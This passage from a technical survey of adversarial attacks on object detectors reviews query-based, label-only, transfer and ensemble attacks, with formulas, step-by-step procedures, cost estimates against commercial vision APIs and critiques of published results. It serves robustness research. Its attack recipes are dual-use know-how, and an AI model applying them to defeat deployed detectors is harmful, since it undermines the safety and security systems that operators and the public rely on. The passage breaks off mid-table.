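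| Full GARSDC, with ResNet and VGG starts | 0.16 | 1,838 | 0.23 | 2,691 |

Much of GARSDC's advantage comes from the surrogate models. When PRFA starts from the same ResNet perturbation, it reaches 0.21 on GFL, compared with 0.18 for GARSDC, and the two tie on YOLOX. Divide and conquer helps a little on GFL and hurts slightly on YOLOX. Adding the VGG perturbation saves by far the most queries, 1,199 on GFL, but the paper doesn't test PRFA with both perturbations. GARSDC is better described as a combination of transfer and query attacks than as proof that evolution beats random search.

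GARSDC's largest relative gains over PRFA are on small and medium objects. On GFL, mAP on small objects was 0.17 after PRFA and 0.05 after GARSDC, while on large objects it was 0.45 and 0.28. Liang and colleagues credit divide and conquer, but the IoU weighting may also contribute. A 25 by 25 patch has an IoU of 0.69 with a 30 by 30 box around it but only 0.016 with a 200 by 200 box, so large objects get little weight late in the search.

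### Searching with labels alone

Without confidence scores, most small changes produce no visible response. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a classifier's label typically changes only when the image is near the decision boundary, where one label gives way to another. Attackers can get around this by measuring the distance to the boundary. They choose a direction $\theta$ and find

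$$g(\theta) = \min \{\, r > 0 : \text{label}(x + r\theta) \neq \text{label}(x) \,\}.$$

A binary search halves the uncertainty in $r$ with every query, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the starting range. The attacker can then compare directions by their values of $r$, which change gradually, even though each query returns only a label.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) minimises this distance over a discrete set of directions. *GuidedRay* (2026) aims for a specific wrong label and uses at least one real image of the target class as a guide. Both methods attack classifiers. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), label-only attacks can require tens of thousands of very similar queries, which makes them vulnerable to defences that store past queries.

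A label-only attacker can get some extra information from a detector, because the box coordinates can shift before the label changes. Even so, recent label-only work has focused on classifiers. The 2026 patch attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues targets detectors but needs scores, because it measures progress by how far the original class's highest confidence falls. BlackCAtt, from December 2025, appears to be the latest attack on detectors that can work with boxes and labels alone.

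### BlackCAtt: finding the pixels that matter

BlackCAtt, an attack by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, starts with an explanation tool called ReX. ReX masks parts of the image, checks whether the detector still finds the object, and ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the detection. It then uses the ranking to build a minimal sufficient pixel set, which produces the detection even when the rest of the image is masked, but no longer does if any pixel is removed from the set. BlackCAtt tries perturbing only the pixels in this set that lie inside the object's bounding box, only those outside it, and all of them together.

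One version adds the ranking to a second map of the regions least associated with the object, then tests different strengths of noise. When it succeeds, it retries with weaker noise and fewer pixels. The other version picks 3 to 15 peaks in the ranking and centres a smooth bump of noise on each.

Many of the important pixels lie outside the object. The pixel sets extended beyond the box in about 62% of cases for YOLOv11, 63% for RT-DETR (a transformer detector) and 75% for Faster R-CNN. In one test on YOLOv11, changing the pixels inside the box once, with no further search, removed 7.8% of detections. Changing those outside removed 3.3%, but the successful changes covered less than a third of the area.

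The label-only tests used COCO images in which the detector found exactly one object. The table gives success rates on YOLOv11 for perturbations with an LPIPS visibility score of at most 0.05.

| Attack | Object vanishes | Label changes | New object appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.29% | 0.12% | 0.59% |
| Noise around the edge of the box | 9.96% | 4.43% | 23.08% |
| BlackCAtt, combined maps | 28.39% | 17.2% | 49.8% |
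| BlackCAtt, noise bumps placed with DRISE | 32.67% | 21.82% | 53.31% |

DRISE, another explanation tool, covers random parts of the image. The results show that knowing which pixels matter helps, but both comparison attacks are weak because neither uses that information. Evaporate Attack, which also works without scores, would have been a stronger comparison.

When scores are available, BlackCAtt can confine an existing attack to the pixel set. Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried this with Square Attack, PRFA and Sparse-RS. Sparse-RS changes at most 0.5% of the image but may change that part strongly. In each cell, the first figure is the attack's success on its own, and the second is its success when confined to the pixel set.

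| Attack | Object vanishes | Label changes | New object appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% → 24.0% | 5.4% → 1.3% | 79.2% → 70.4% |
| PRFA | 17.7% → 11.2% | 0.2% → 0.3% | 55.6% → 56.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% → 64.1% | 5.6% → 3.2% | 88.2% → 73.7% |

The paper claims that Square Attack keeps a similar success rate when restricted to 7.2% of the image. That is fair for removing objects, but Square Attack rarely changes labels even without the restriction, and the restriction cuts those successes by three quarters.

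Square Attack averaged 274 queries when removing objects, but the paper separately reports about 2,125 more for finding the pixel set. An attacker can reuse the set for all three goals, but not for another image. The averages also apparently cover only successful attacks. If the 72.3% of attempts that failed had each counted as 3,500 iterations, Square Attack's average would have exceeded 2,500. These figures therefore aren't comparable with the averages in the PRFA and GARSDC papers.

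Removal was much harder in images with several detections, where Square Attack's success rate fell to 4.4%. BlackCAtt's score-based version matched that rate with fewer than half the queries, though this count again excludes the search for the pixel set. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that some attacks fail because an image contains several independent sufficient pixel sets and BlackCAtt finds only one. This resembles the replacement-box problem, since the detector can still use other evidence for the same object.

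### Creating objects from hidden candidates

In these tests, adding one false box was easier than removing a real one, even though the attacker can't see candidates below the detector's score cutoff. Adding many boxes is harder. In *Steal Now and Attack Later*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to create enough "ghost" objects to slow a detector down. Their attack starts with objects that the detector already reports, so it doesn't need to see the hidden candidates.

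The attacker first collects pictures of objects that a detector recognises, using public datasets, and divides the target image into a grid. The attack pastes objects into cells with too few detections and submits the whole image, so one query tests every cell. The pasted objects may be plainly visible at first, but the attack then weakens the changes step by step until they fit the perturbation budget. If a cell loses its ghost objects as this happens, the attack tries a new patch there. Label-only attacks on classifiers often work similarly, starting from an image that already fools the model and moving it closer to the original.

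Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it added more than 20 objects within 4,000 queries. The table shows results on 100 images with patches from COCO. The budget is in colour steps out of 255.

| Victim | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Budget 24 | Budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 1% | 7% | 13% | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2% | 10% | 21% | 35% |
| RetinaNet | 3% | 9% | 22% | 37% |
| FCOS | 5% | 12% | 29% | 49% |
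| YOLOv8 | 8% | 15% | 42% | 81% |
| SSD300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google Cloud | 0% | 0% | 11% | 15% |

The attack needs large changes to the image. PRFA and GARSDC use a perturbation budget of 12.75, but even with a budget of 16, this attack's success rate does not exceed 15% on any detector. Chen and colleagues say a white-box attack reaches 100% by the same criterion, with fewer iterations and a smaller budget.

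The attack failed completely on SSD300 because it favours patches containing several small objects, which SSD300 is poor at finding. It also failed completely on Azure because Azure discards objects smaller than 5% of the image, so no more than 20 detectable objects can fit unless their boxes overlap. Dark, uniform backgrounds also made the attack difficult because few pasted objects could blend into them.

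The source of the patches made little difference. The attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded 35% of the time with patches collected using Faster R-CNN itself, 31% with patches collected using YOLOv8, and 36% with patches collected using Google's service. An attacker can therefore collect the patches on a private computer, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this would cost less than $3 for 500 images.

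Their claim that an attack costs less than $1 on average is harder to accept for Google's service. At the $1.50 per 1,000 requests they quote, a full run of 4,000 queries costs $6. The experiments also count objects without measuring delay, so they don't show how much the attack slows a real system.

Some attackers can't query the victim detector at all. *SSMI* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) locates objects with a segmentation network and replaces their pixels with nearby background. It then rebuilds an image that a machine can recognise and copies selected pixels from it into the original. The largest fall in mAP was 36%.

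### What people and filters notice

An attack can stay within its perturbation budget and still be easy to notice. *How stealthy is stealthy?* tested four score-based attacks that each tried to make an image classifier label a cat as a dog. SimBA changes the image along one simple direction at a time, and SimBA-DCT does the same with wave patterns. ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, estimates gradients from queries, blurs them, and uses a local surrogate to decide which parts of the image to change.

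| Attack | Confidence loss under 0.3 after JPEG | Survives JPEG | Automatic detection (AUC) | People see little or no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.33% | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 4.00% | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.67% | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 26.67% | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |

An image "survives" JPEG compression if it loses less than 0.05 of its confidence. AUC measures how well a simple program separates attacked images from clean ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the share of ratings in a survey of 127 people that were "not altered" or "slightly visible".

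Square Attack fooled the classifier on 137 of 150 images, but more than half of the survey ratings of its changes were "very much visible". The survey used a perturbation budget of 0.05, as did the PRFA and GARSDC experiments. PRFA also builds its pattern from squares, so its changes are probably conspicuous too, although the squares might look different in the detectors' larger images.

The paper's conclusion overstates how well ECLIPSE withstands compression. It reports "adversarial success" in 89% of cases, compared with 27% for Square Attack, but these figures count images that lost less than 0.3 of their confidence. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the "dog" score exceeds 0.5, so a loss of 0.2 could be enough to change the label back to "cat". By the stricter survival measure, ECLIPSE leads Square Attack by only about three percentage points.

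## Attacks computed on one substitute detector

GARSDC depends heavily on perturbations that the attacker computes on surrogates before querying the victim. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker runs a white-box attack on a surrogate and shows the perturbed image to the victim once, without using queries to refine it. The victim's operator has no stream of near-identical images to notice, but the attacker cannot correct a perturbation that fails.

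### Why a perturbation can carry over

Let $g^s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image, and $g^v$ the gradient of the victim's loss. If the attacker moves every colour value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, the victim's loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_v \approx \epsilon \sum_i g^v_i \,\mathrm{sign}(g^s_i).$$

Changing a colour value helps the attack if the surrogate's and the victim's derivatives have the same sign there, and hurts it otherwise. If the victim's derivatives are all equally large and a share $p$ of them agree in sign with the surrogate's, the attacker gets a fraction $2p - 1$ of the increase that a white-box step would give. Random noise matches the victim's signs about half the time, so it gains nothing on average. Agreement on 60% of the values gives a fifth of the white-box effect. The approximation holds only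 for small changes, but it shows that an attack can transfer between detectors that aren't very alike.

Detectors may agree for several reasons. Many use the same backbone, and backbones often start as image classifiers trained on the same photographs. Most public detectors then learn from COCO. Even detectors with different layers may rely on the same parts of an object, such as a dog's head.

The rest of the detector varies more. The neck combines feature maps of different sizes, and the head turns them into boxes and class scores. Ding, Chen and colleagues argue in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* that attacks on a detector's output overfit to its neck and head. A perturbation that suppresses YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates exploits YOLOv3's templates and loss, which FCOS doesn't share. In their tests, TOG images computed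 on YOLOv3 cut that detector's mAP from 0.521 to 0.004, but cut the average mAP of seven other detectors only from 0.636 to 0.373.

Extra steps can worsen overfitting, so Liang and colleagues stopped at 20 steps when they prepared GARSDC's starting perturbations. Resizing the image for the victim detector can also weaken a perturbation.

### UEA: scrambling the backbone's features

Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, trained UEA's generator, the network that perturbs the images, with a VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. Besides DAG's class loss, the generator's training loss has two terms that keep the image looking natural and a feature loss:

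$$L_{\text{fea}} = \sum_m \left\| A_m \odot (X_m - R_m) \right\|_2.$$

$X_m$ is the feature map at layer $m$ of the backbone, and $R_m$ is a random map that stays fixed throughout training. Lowering the loss pulls the image's features towards these random values. The weights $A_m$ make this pull strongest inside likely objects. To compute a pixel's weight, the attacker adds up the scores of the region proposals that cover it and divides by the total number of proposals. Wei and colleagues attacked two middle layers of VGG16.

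The UEA generator was trained on 5,011 PASCAL VOC images and tested on 4,952 others. UEA and DAG both lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.70 to 0.05. On SSD300, which neither attack had used, DAG lowered mAP only from 0.68 to 0.64, while UEA lowered it to 0.20. With the class loss alone, the generator had little effect on SSD300, so most of the transfer came from the feature loss.

Wei and colleagues expect UEA to work on most detectors because most have a feature network, but the only unseen victim they tested, SSD300, has the same VGG16 backbone as the surrogate.

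The comparison with DAG is also uneven, because DAG often stops after very faint changes, while UEA sets no limit on how much any pixel can change. Chow and colleagues found UEA's changes the most visible of the four attacks they compared, although Wei and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. Part of UEA's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes.

The generator's clearest benefit is speed. Once trained, it takes 0.01 seconds per image, compared with 9.3 seconds for DAG, so an attacker can perturb every frame of a video. On ImageNet VID, a video dataset, UEA lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.43 to 0.03 and SSD300's from 0.50 to 0.06.

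### RAD: attacking the pixels that matter

Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, looked for something that detectors share even when their backbones differ. They chose the relevance map, which shows how much each pixel contributes to a detection. To compute it, the attacker starts at the detector's output and works back towards the pixels, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed it:

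$$R_n^{(l)} = \sum_m \frac{a_n w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w^+_{n'm}}\, R_m^{(l+1)}.$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of unit $n$ in layer $l$, and $w^+_{nm}$ is its weight to unit $m$ in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. If a unit with relevance 1 gets 0.6 from one input and 0.2 from another, those inputs receive relevance 0.75 and 0.25. (Layers with negative activations need a longer formula.)

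Each step is differentiable, so the attacker can find out how changing the pixels would change the map. RAD works as follows:

1. Choose the 20 most confident boxes and compute one relevance map for their class scores.
2. Compute the gradient that weakens the map. Average it over four copies of the image, each half as bright as the one before.
3. Change the image along this gradient and keep every colour value within 16 steps of the original.
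4. Repeat ten times.

In an early version without the darker copies, attacking class scores reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 20.5, while attacking box sizes reduced it only to 32.5. Adding the darker copies to the class-score attack lowered the mAP to 17.0.

Chen and colleagues used YOLOv3 as the surrogate and perturbed all 5,000 COCO validation images. RAD cut YOLOv3's mAP from 33.4 to 0.7. The table gives the mAP of the eight victims, which the attack had no access to.

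| Victim | Clean | Resizing and random noise | DAG | RAD | Drop under RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 14.6 | 50.2% |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 16.3 | 57.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 17.0 | 58.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 20.4 | 51.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 19.1 | 55.1% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 22.3 | 51.2% |
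| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 23.8 | 49.3% |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 35.0 | 35.1% |

The paper's abstract claims that all eight scores more than halved, but Hybrid Task Cascade's score fell by slightly less than half, and EfficientDet's by much less than half.

The third column is a control that other transfer papers should include. Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 416 pixels on the longer side, to suit YOLOv3, and added random noise. These changes alone accounted for 9.1 of the 23.7 points that Faster R-CNN lost under RAD. The control probably overstates the loss unrelated to the attack, because its noise had a standard deviation of 9 colour steps, while RAD's changes had a root mean square of about 6.5.

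DAG transferred much better here than in the UEA paper. Chen and colleagues had replaced its update rule because the original perturbations were too small for a fair comparison. RAD still did better on every victim, but the paper doesn't make clear whether DAG also used the darker copies. If only RAD used them, they could account for more than half of its lead on Faster R-CNN.

Chen and colleagues argue that RAD transfers because different detectors have similar relevance maps. This explanation is less well supported than the attack's results, because they show example pictures but don't measure the similarity. They also released the perturbed images as a dataset called AOCO, which lets developers test a detector without running the attack.

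### OSFD: moving the evidence off the object

OSFD returns to the backbone but treats its features differently from UEA. Ding and colleagues observed that a backbone responds strongly where there is an object and hardly at all elsewhere, and that the strong responses move with the object if the image rotates. Their attack weakens the responses on the object and strengthens those around it. The attacker maximises

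$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \left[ F_{ij}(T(x+\delta)) - k\,F_{ij}(x) \right]^2,$$

where $F_{ij}$ is feature $j$ at stage $i$ of the backbone, $N_i$ is the number of features at that stage, $T$ is a random alteration of the image and $k$ is 3.

Suppose a feature on the dog has the value 10 in both the clean and the perturbed image. Its squared difference is $(10 - 30)^2 = 400$. Lowering the perturbed value to 5 increases this to 625, while raising it to 15 reduces it to 225, so the attack lowers the feature. Just outside the dog, the clean value is 0. If $T$ rotates the image and part of the dog moves there, the perturbed value might be 2. Raising it to 6 increases the squared difference from 4 to 36, so the attack raises this feature. The detector then gets weak evidence for the dog at its actual location and misleading evidence beside it.

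When $k = 1$, the difference is zero for an unaltered feature, so the loss initially gives the attack no direction in which to change it. Setting $k = 3$ makes the attack start by reducing strong features.

One step of the attack goes like this:

1. Add the current perturbation to the image.
2. Rotate the result by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the image. In parallel, enlarge it slightly and pad it at random. Then blur.
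3. Compute the backbone's features for the altered images and compare them with three times the features of the clean image.
4. Update the perturbation with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, and keep it within 5 of the 255 colour steps.

The enlargement depends on the size of a randomly chosen object. For an object of height $b_h$ in an image of height $I_h$, the limit is

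$$s_h = \min\left(1 + 0.8\,\frac{b_h}{I_h},\; 1.1\right).$$

Any object taller than an eighth of the image reaches the cap of 1.1, so the adjustment affects only small objects.

Ding and colleagues ran 200 attack steps on each of 2,000 PASCAL VOC images, using four surrogates in turn and eight victim detectors, all trained on COCO. TOG and the other comparison attacks also used momentum and DIM, an older method that randomly resizes and pads the image. The table gives the average mAP of the seven detectors other than the surrogate.

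| Surrogate | Backbone | TOG | OSFD with DIM | Full OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 0.373 | 0.150 | 0.118 |
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 0.215 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.039 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin Transformer | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.054 |

OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN removed about 94% of the other detectors' mAP, which is close to white-box performance. RAD removed far less with more than three times the nominal perturbation budget, though the datasets, surrogates and number of steps differ. The comparison may also favor OSFD because its changes can exceed the nominal budget.

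Running for 200 steps, ten times as many as Liang and colleagues used, may have hurt the comparison attacks by overfitting them to the surrogate. Ding and colleagues don't report shorter runs. OSFD should be less prone to overfitting because its alterations give the surrogate a slightly different image at each step.

The ablation used Faster R-CNN as the surrogate.

| Version | Average mAP of the other seven detectors |
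|---|---|
| Full OSFD | 0.039 |
| Without blur | 0.046 |
| Without resizing | 0.048 |
| Without rotation | 0.062 |
| Without any of the three | 0.195 |

Without the three alterations, OSFD transfers worse than TOG with DIM, which reached 0.130. This fits the explanation above that when the perturbed features stay lined up with the clean ones, the loss can only suppress them. The loss also matters. NRDM, an older attack equivalent to OSFD with DIM and $k = 1$, left an average of 0.147, while $k = 3$ left 0.058. Ding and colleagues didn't combine TOG with their own alterations, so it's unclear how much those would help an ordinary attack on the output.

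### T-SEA: making one surrogate act like several

OSFD varies the image during the attack but keeps the surrogate fixed. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) varies the image, the surrogate and the perturbation, which is a patch that hides people from the detector. The attacker trains the patch on many photographs, then pastes it onto the centre of each person in new ones. The patch covers a small area but can take any colour, so its results aren't comparable with those of faint perturbations.

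Huang and colleagues treat making a patch as a kind of training. A network that learns from too few images overfits to them, and a patch that learns from one detector overfits to that detector. In learning theory, the gap between performance on training data and on new data grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log c}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $c$ measures the model's complexity. For a patch, the examples include both images and detectors. An attacker can therefore try to increase $N$ or reduce the patch's freedom to fit details. T-SEA does this in three ways:

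- It crops, rotates, flips and recolours the training images slightly.
- It alters the surrogate at random using a method called ShakeDrop. A residual block normally computes $z + F(z)$, adding the output of its layers to its input. Half the time, T-SEA multiplies $F(z)$ by a random number between 0 and 2, which creates a slightly different detector.
- It covers part of the patch with a grey square in 90% of the training steps, so that the patch can't depend on one small area. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's.

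The formula is more of a motivation than a guarantee, since a thousand altered copies of YOLOv5 are not a thousand independently trained detectors.

The attacker trained on 614 images from INRIA, a dataset of photographs of people, and tested on 288 others. Huang and colleagues treat each detector's predictions on clean images as correct, so every detector starts with an mAP of 100. They built T-SEA on AdvPatch, an earlier patch attack.

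| Surrogate | Surrogate's mAP under T-SEA | Other seven, AdvPatch | Other seven, T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73 | 36.46 | 9.16 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 57.19 | 40.28 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.51 | 61.83 | 47.93 |
| YOLOv4 | 4.22 | 36.17 | 14.18 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 4.11 | 55.90 | 42.35 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37 | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08 | 26.75 | 10.91 |
| SSD | 5.13 | 51.61 | 19.29 |

T-SEA transferred better with every surrogate, but the choice of surrogate made a large difference. YOLOv3-tiny was the easiest detector to fool directly, but attacks computed on it transferred worst to other detectors. A white-box score is therefore of little use in choosing a surrogate. A plain grey patch lowered the average mAP of the seven victims in the YOLOv2 row to about 75, so covering part of a person explains only a small part of the effect.

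Much of the gain came from simpler changes. Before adding the three techniques, Huang and colleagues slowed the decline of the learning rate and made the patch smaller during training. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, these changes alone lowered the average from 36.46 to 16.59, almost three quarters of the total improvement, and the three techniques then lowered it to 9.16.

With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, random changes to the images alone lowered the average score from 48.25 to 42.42. ShakeDrop alone lowered it to 39.40, the grey square alone to 32.54, and all three together to 19.59. Huang and colleagues describe the 48.25 baseline as their adjusted version, but its scores are identical to those of AdvPatch in another of their tables. If the baseline is mislabelled, the drop to 19.59 also includes the benefit of the adjustments.

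The YOLOv5 patch was less effective on COCO images of people, where the seven victim detectors averaged 38.87, about twice their score on INRIA images. AdvPatch was even less effective on the COCO images, with an average of 52.54.

### Does a shared backbone help?

Liang and colleagues made adversarial images on three substitute detectors and tested them on nine detectors. They report that perturbations transfer more easily between detectors with the same kind of backbone. However, images made on a ResNet detector worked on most of the others, so a shared backbone may not be essential.

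Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an attack computed on a surrogate with the same backbone as the victim doesn't necessarily cause a large drop in mAP. Four of the seven detectors in their EBAD test use ResNet-50. The table below shows these four, with the relative mAP drops averaged by type of surrogate.

| Victim | Attacked directly | Three surrogates with ResNet-50 | Three surrogates with other backbones |
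|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| RetinaNet | 27.4% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| FCOS | 18.3% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| DETR | 8.0% | 7.8% | 7.9% |

Across the four victims, a shared backbone raised the average drop from 7.9% to 9.9%. Most of the increase came from RetinaNet, and DETR showed no benefit. But the attack was too weak to settle whether a shared backbone helps, since it did little damage to DETR even with DETR's own gradients.

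The pattern is much clearer for stronger attacks. The next table shows the relative drops in Ding and colleagues' experiment for adversarial images computed on VFNet, which uses ResNet-50.

| Victim | Backbone | Drop under TOG | Drop under OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 93% | 99.8% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 82% | 99% |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 78% | 99% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 73% | 98% |
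| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 46% | 88% |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 44% | 83% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin Transformer | 43% | 87% |

The four victims with ResNet backbones lost far more accuracy than the others. TOG targets the detector's output, so the advantage of a shared backbone isn't limited to attacks that target the backbone. Detectors that share ResNet-50 often start training from the same published weights, which probably makes their features more alike than the shared design alone would.

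The pattern doesn't hold for every family. YOLOX's backbone is a modified Darknet, but TOG images made on YOLOv3 reduced YOLOX's mAP by 45%, the same proportion as for FCOS.

RAD's results are hard to interpret on whether attacks transfer better when the surrogate shares the target's backbone. Chen and colleagues tried both YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN as surrogates for attacking Cascade Mask R-CNN, which has the same ResNeXt-101 backbone as their Mask R-CNN. Its detection mAP fell to 22.3 with YOLOv3 and only to 33.1 with Mask R-CNN, which suggests that sharing a backbone didn't help. But Cascade Mask R-CNN also outlines each object, and the mAP of its outlines fell further with Mask R-CNN (to 11.1) than with YOLOv3 (to 18.6). The two scores normally fall together, so the paper may have used different settings for them.

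A shared ResNet backbone probably helps a strong attack considerably, but the results of Nguyen and colleagues show that it does not guarantee that a weak attack will succeed. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim could reasonably start with a ResNet surrogate because ResNets are so common. In the OSFD experiment, however, the best surrogate for YOLOv3 and YOLOX was Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone.

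### Transformers and open-vocabulary detectors

Yahn and colleagues write that surrogate attacks such as UEA and RAD perform poorly when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's, and cite earlier work that found them weak against detection transformers. In the OSFD results, however, DETR was among the easiest victims. This may be because DETR's transformer takes its features from a ResNet-50 backbone, and an attack on a ResNet surrogate can damage those features before they reach the transformer.

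Mask R-CNN with a Swin Transformer is a better test of a transformer backbone. OSFD images made on the three convolutional surrogates cut this detector's mAP from 0.656 to between 0.077 and 0.172. It kept more of its accuracy than DETR did. Ding and colleagues didn't test DINO.

An attacker can also choose a transformer as the surrogate. Yahn and colleagues describe GALD, which computes perturbations on transformer classifiers and transfers them to detectors with similar architectures, but they consider it less effective than attacking the detector directly. T-SEA would need changes for a transformer surrogate because its ShakeDrop technique relies on the residual blocks of convolutional networks. Huang and colleagues say the other two techniques in T-SEA can be used unchanged.

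Open-vocabulary detectors find objects that the user names in a text prompt. They learn from images paired with text as well as from ordinary detection data. Nguyen and colleagues attacked one such detector, GLIP, with images computed on each of six other detectors, and it lost between 3.0% and 5.3% of its mAP. It lost 14.9% when they computed the images on GLIP itself. Grounding DINO, which adds text prompts to the detector DINO, lost less than 10% even when they computed the images on several substitutes together.

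Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer designs and larger training sets make these detectors more robust. Training on data other than COCO could also hinder transfer by making a detector's features less like those of a surrogate trained only on COCO. The evidence for either explanation is weak, because all these figures come from EBAD, which did little damage to GLIP even when it used GLIP's own gradients. Running OSFD from a Swin surrogate against GLIP and Grounding DINO would be a more demanding test.

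## Attacks that combine substitutes, scene context and queries

A perturbation computed on one surrogate exploits weaknesses specific to that detector as well as weaknesses it shares with the victim. An attacker can rely less on any one detector by attacking several surrogates together, or can use a few queries to find out which of several perturbations works. CAA, ZQA and EBAD, three attacks from one research group, combine these methods in different ways. All three try to give one chosen object a particular false label, which is harder than causing just any error.

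### Why several surrogates can help

Suppose that each detector's gradient has two parts of equal length, one that all detectors share and one of its own, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between the victim's gradient and the average gradient of $N$ surrogates is then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\,(1 + 1/N)}}.$$

This gives 0.50 for one surrogate, 0.58 for two and 0.65 for five, and never more than 0.71. Averaging preserves the part the surrogates share while their individual parts partly cancel, so each extra surrogate helps less than the one before. Real surrogates vary in how much they share with the victim, and adding one that shares little can make the average worse.

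In practice the attacker adds up the surrogates' losses and lowers the sum:

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, L_i(x+\delta,\, y^*),$$

where $L_i$ is the training loss of surrogate $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its weight and $y^*$ is the false output the attacker wants. Classifiers nearly all use the same loss, so equal weights work reasonably well for them. Detectors have different losses on very different scales. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, the paper that introduced EBAD, found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's when the attacker wanted a particular false label.

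In a hypothetical case, the loss is 60 for YOLOv3 and 1 for Faster R-CNN. Raising one colour value by one step lowers the YOLOv3 loss by 0.2% and raises the Faster R-CNN loss by 10%.

| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| Effect of the change, equal weights | −0.12 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| Balanced weight | 0.508 | 30.5 | |
| Weighted loss | 30.5 | 30.5 | 61 |
| Effect of the change, balanced weights | −0.06 | +3.05 | +2.99 |

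With equal weights, the attack makes the change, although it barely helps against YOLOv3 and does a lot of harm against Faster R-CNN. With balanced weights, it moves the colour value the other way. The balanced weights come from EBAD's formula,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(x, y^*)}{N\, L_i(x, y^*)},$$

which makes every weighted loss equal at the start. They don't have to add up to 1, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and a common factor doesn't affect the sign. The formula uses the losses on the clean image, so the balance can drift during the attack if one loss falls faster than the other.

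### CAA: changing the rest of the scene

If a detector uses an object's surroundings to label it, a false label may transfer better when it fits the rest of the scene. CAA therefore changes the labels of other objects too. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the attacker wants the victim to label a bird as a table. CAA also changes a second bird's label to chair and may add a chair where there is nothing, using both chairs as helper objects.

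CAA picks the helpers' labels from a co-occurrence graph. To build the graph, it counts how often each pair of classes appears together in a public dataset, then divides each count by the total for the first class. The arrow from "table" to "chair" has the value 0.46. The paper describes this as the probability that a chair appears in an image with a table, but the values for each class add up to 1, so it is the chair's share of the objects found with tables. If every table came with one chair and one person, both would get 0.5 even though both were always there. Two more graphs record typical distances and sizes, which determine where an invented object goes.

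An attack plan is a list of the labels that the victim should report. CAA works through increasingly long plans:

1. Start with a plan that changes only the chosen object. Compute a perturbation on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together, using TOG's update, and submit the image.
2. If the victim doesn't report the false label, add a helper. Draw its label at random from the graph, so that frequent companions of the false label are the most likely choices.
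3. Compute a perturbation for the new plan and submit it. Stop after a success or after five helpers.

This takes two to six queries. The attacker needs only the victim model's predicted boxes and labels, and uses them only to decide when to stop, so they never influence which label comes next.

Cai and colleagues tested CAA on 500 images from each of PASCAL VOC and COCO, with two to six objects per image. The false label was a random class that didn't appear in the original image. The attack succeeded if the victim predicted that label for a box whose IoU with the chosen object exceeded 0.3. The table gives average success rates on six victims: RetinaNet, Libra R-CNN, FoveaBox, FreeAnchor, DETR and Deformable DETR. Budgets are in colour steps out of 255. Winter and colleagues found that CAA's budget limits each step of the search, not the total change.

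| Dataset and budget | Chosen object only | Helpers with random labels | Helpers from the graph (CAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
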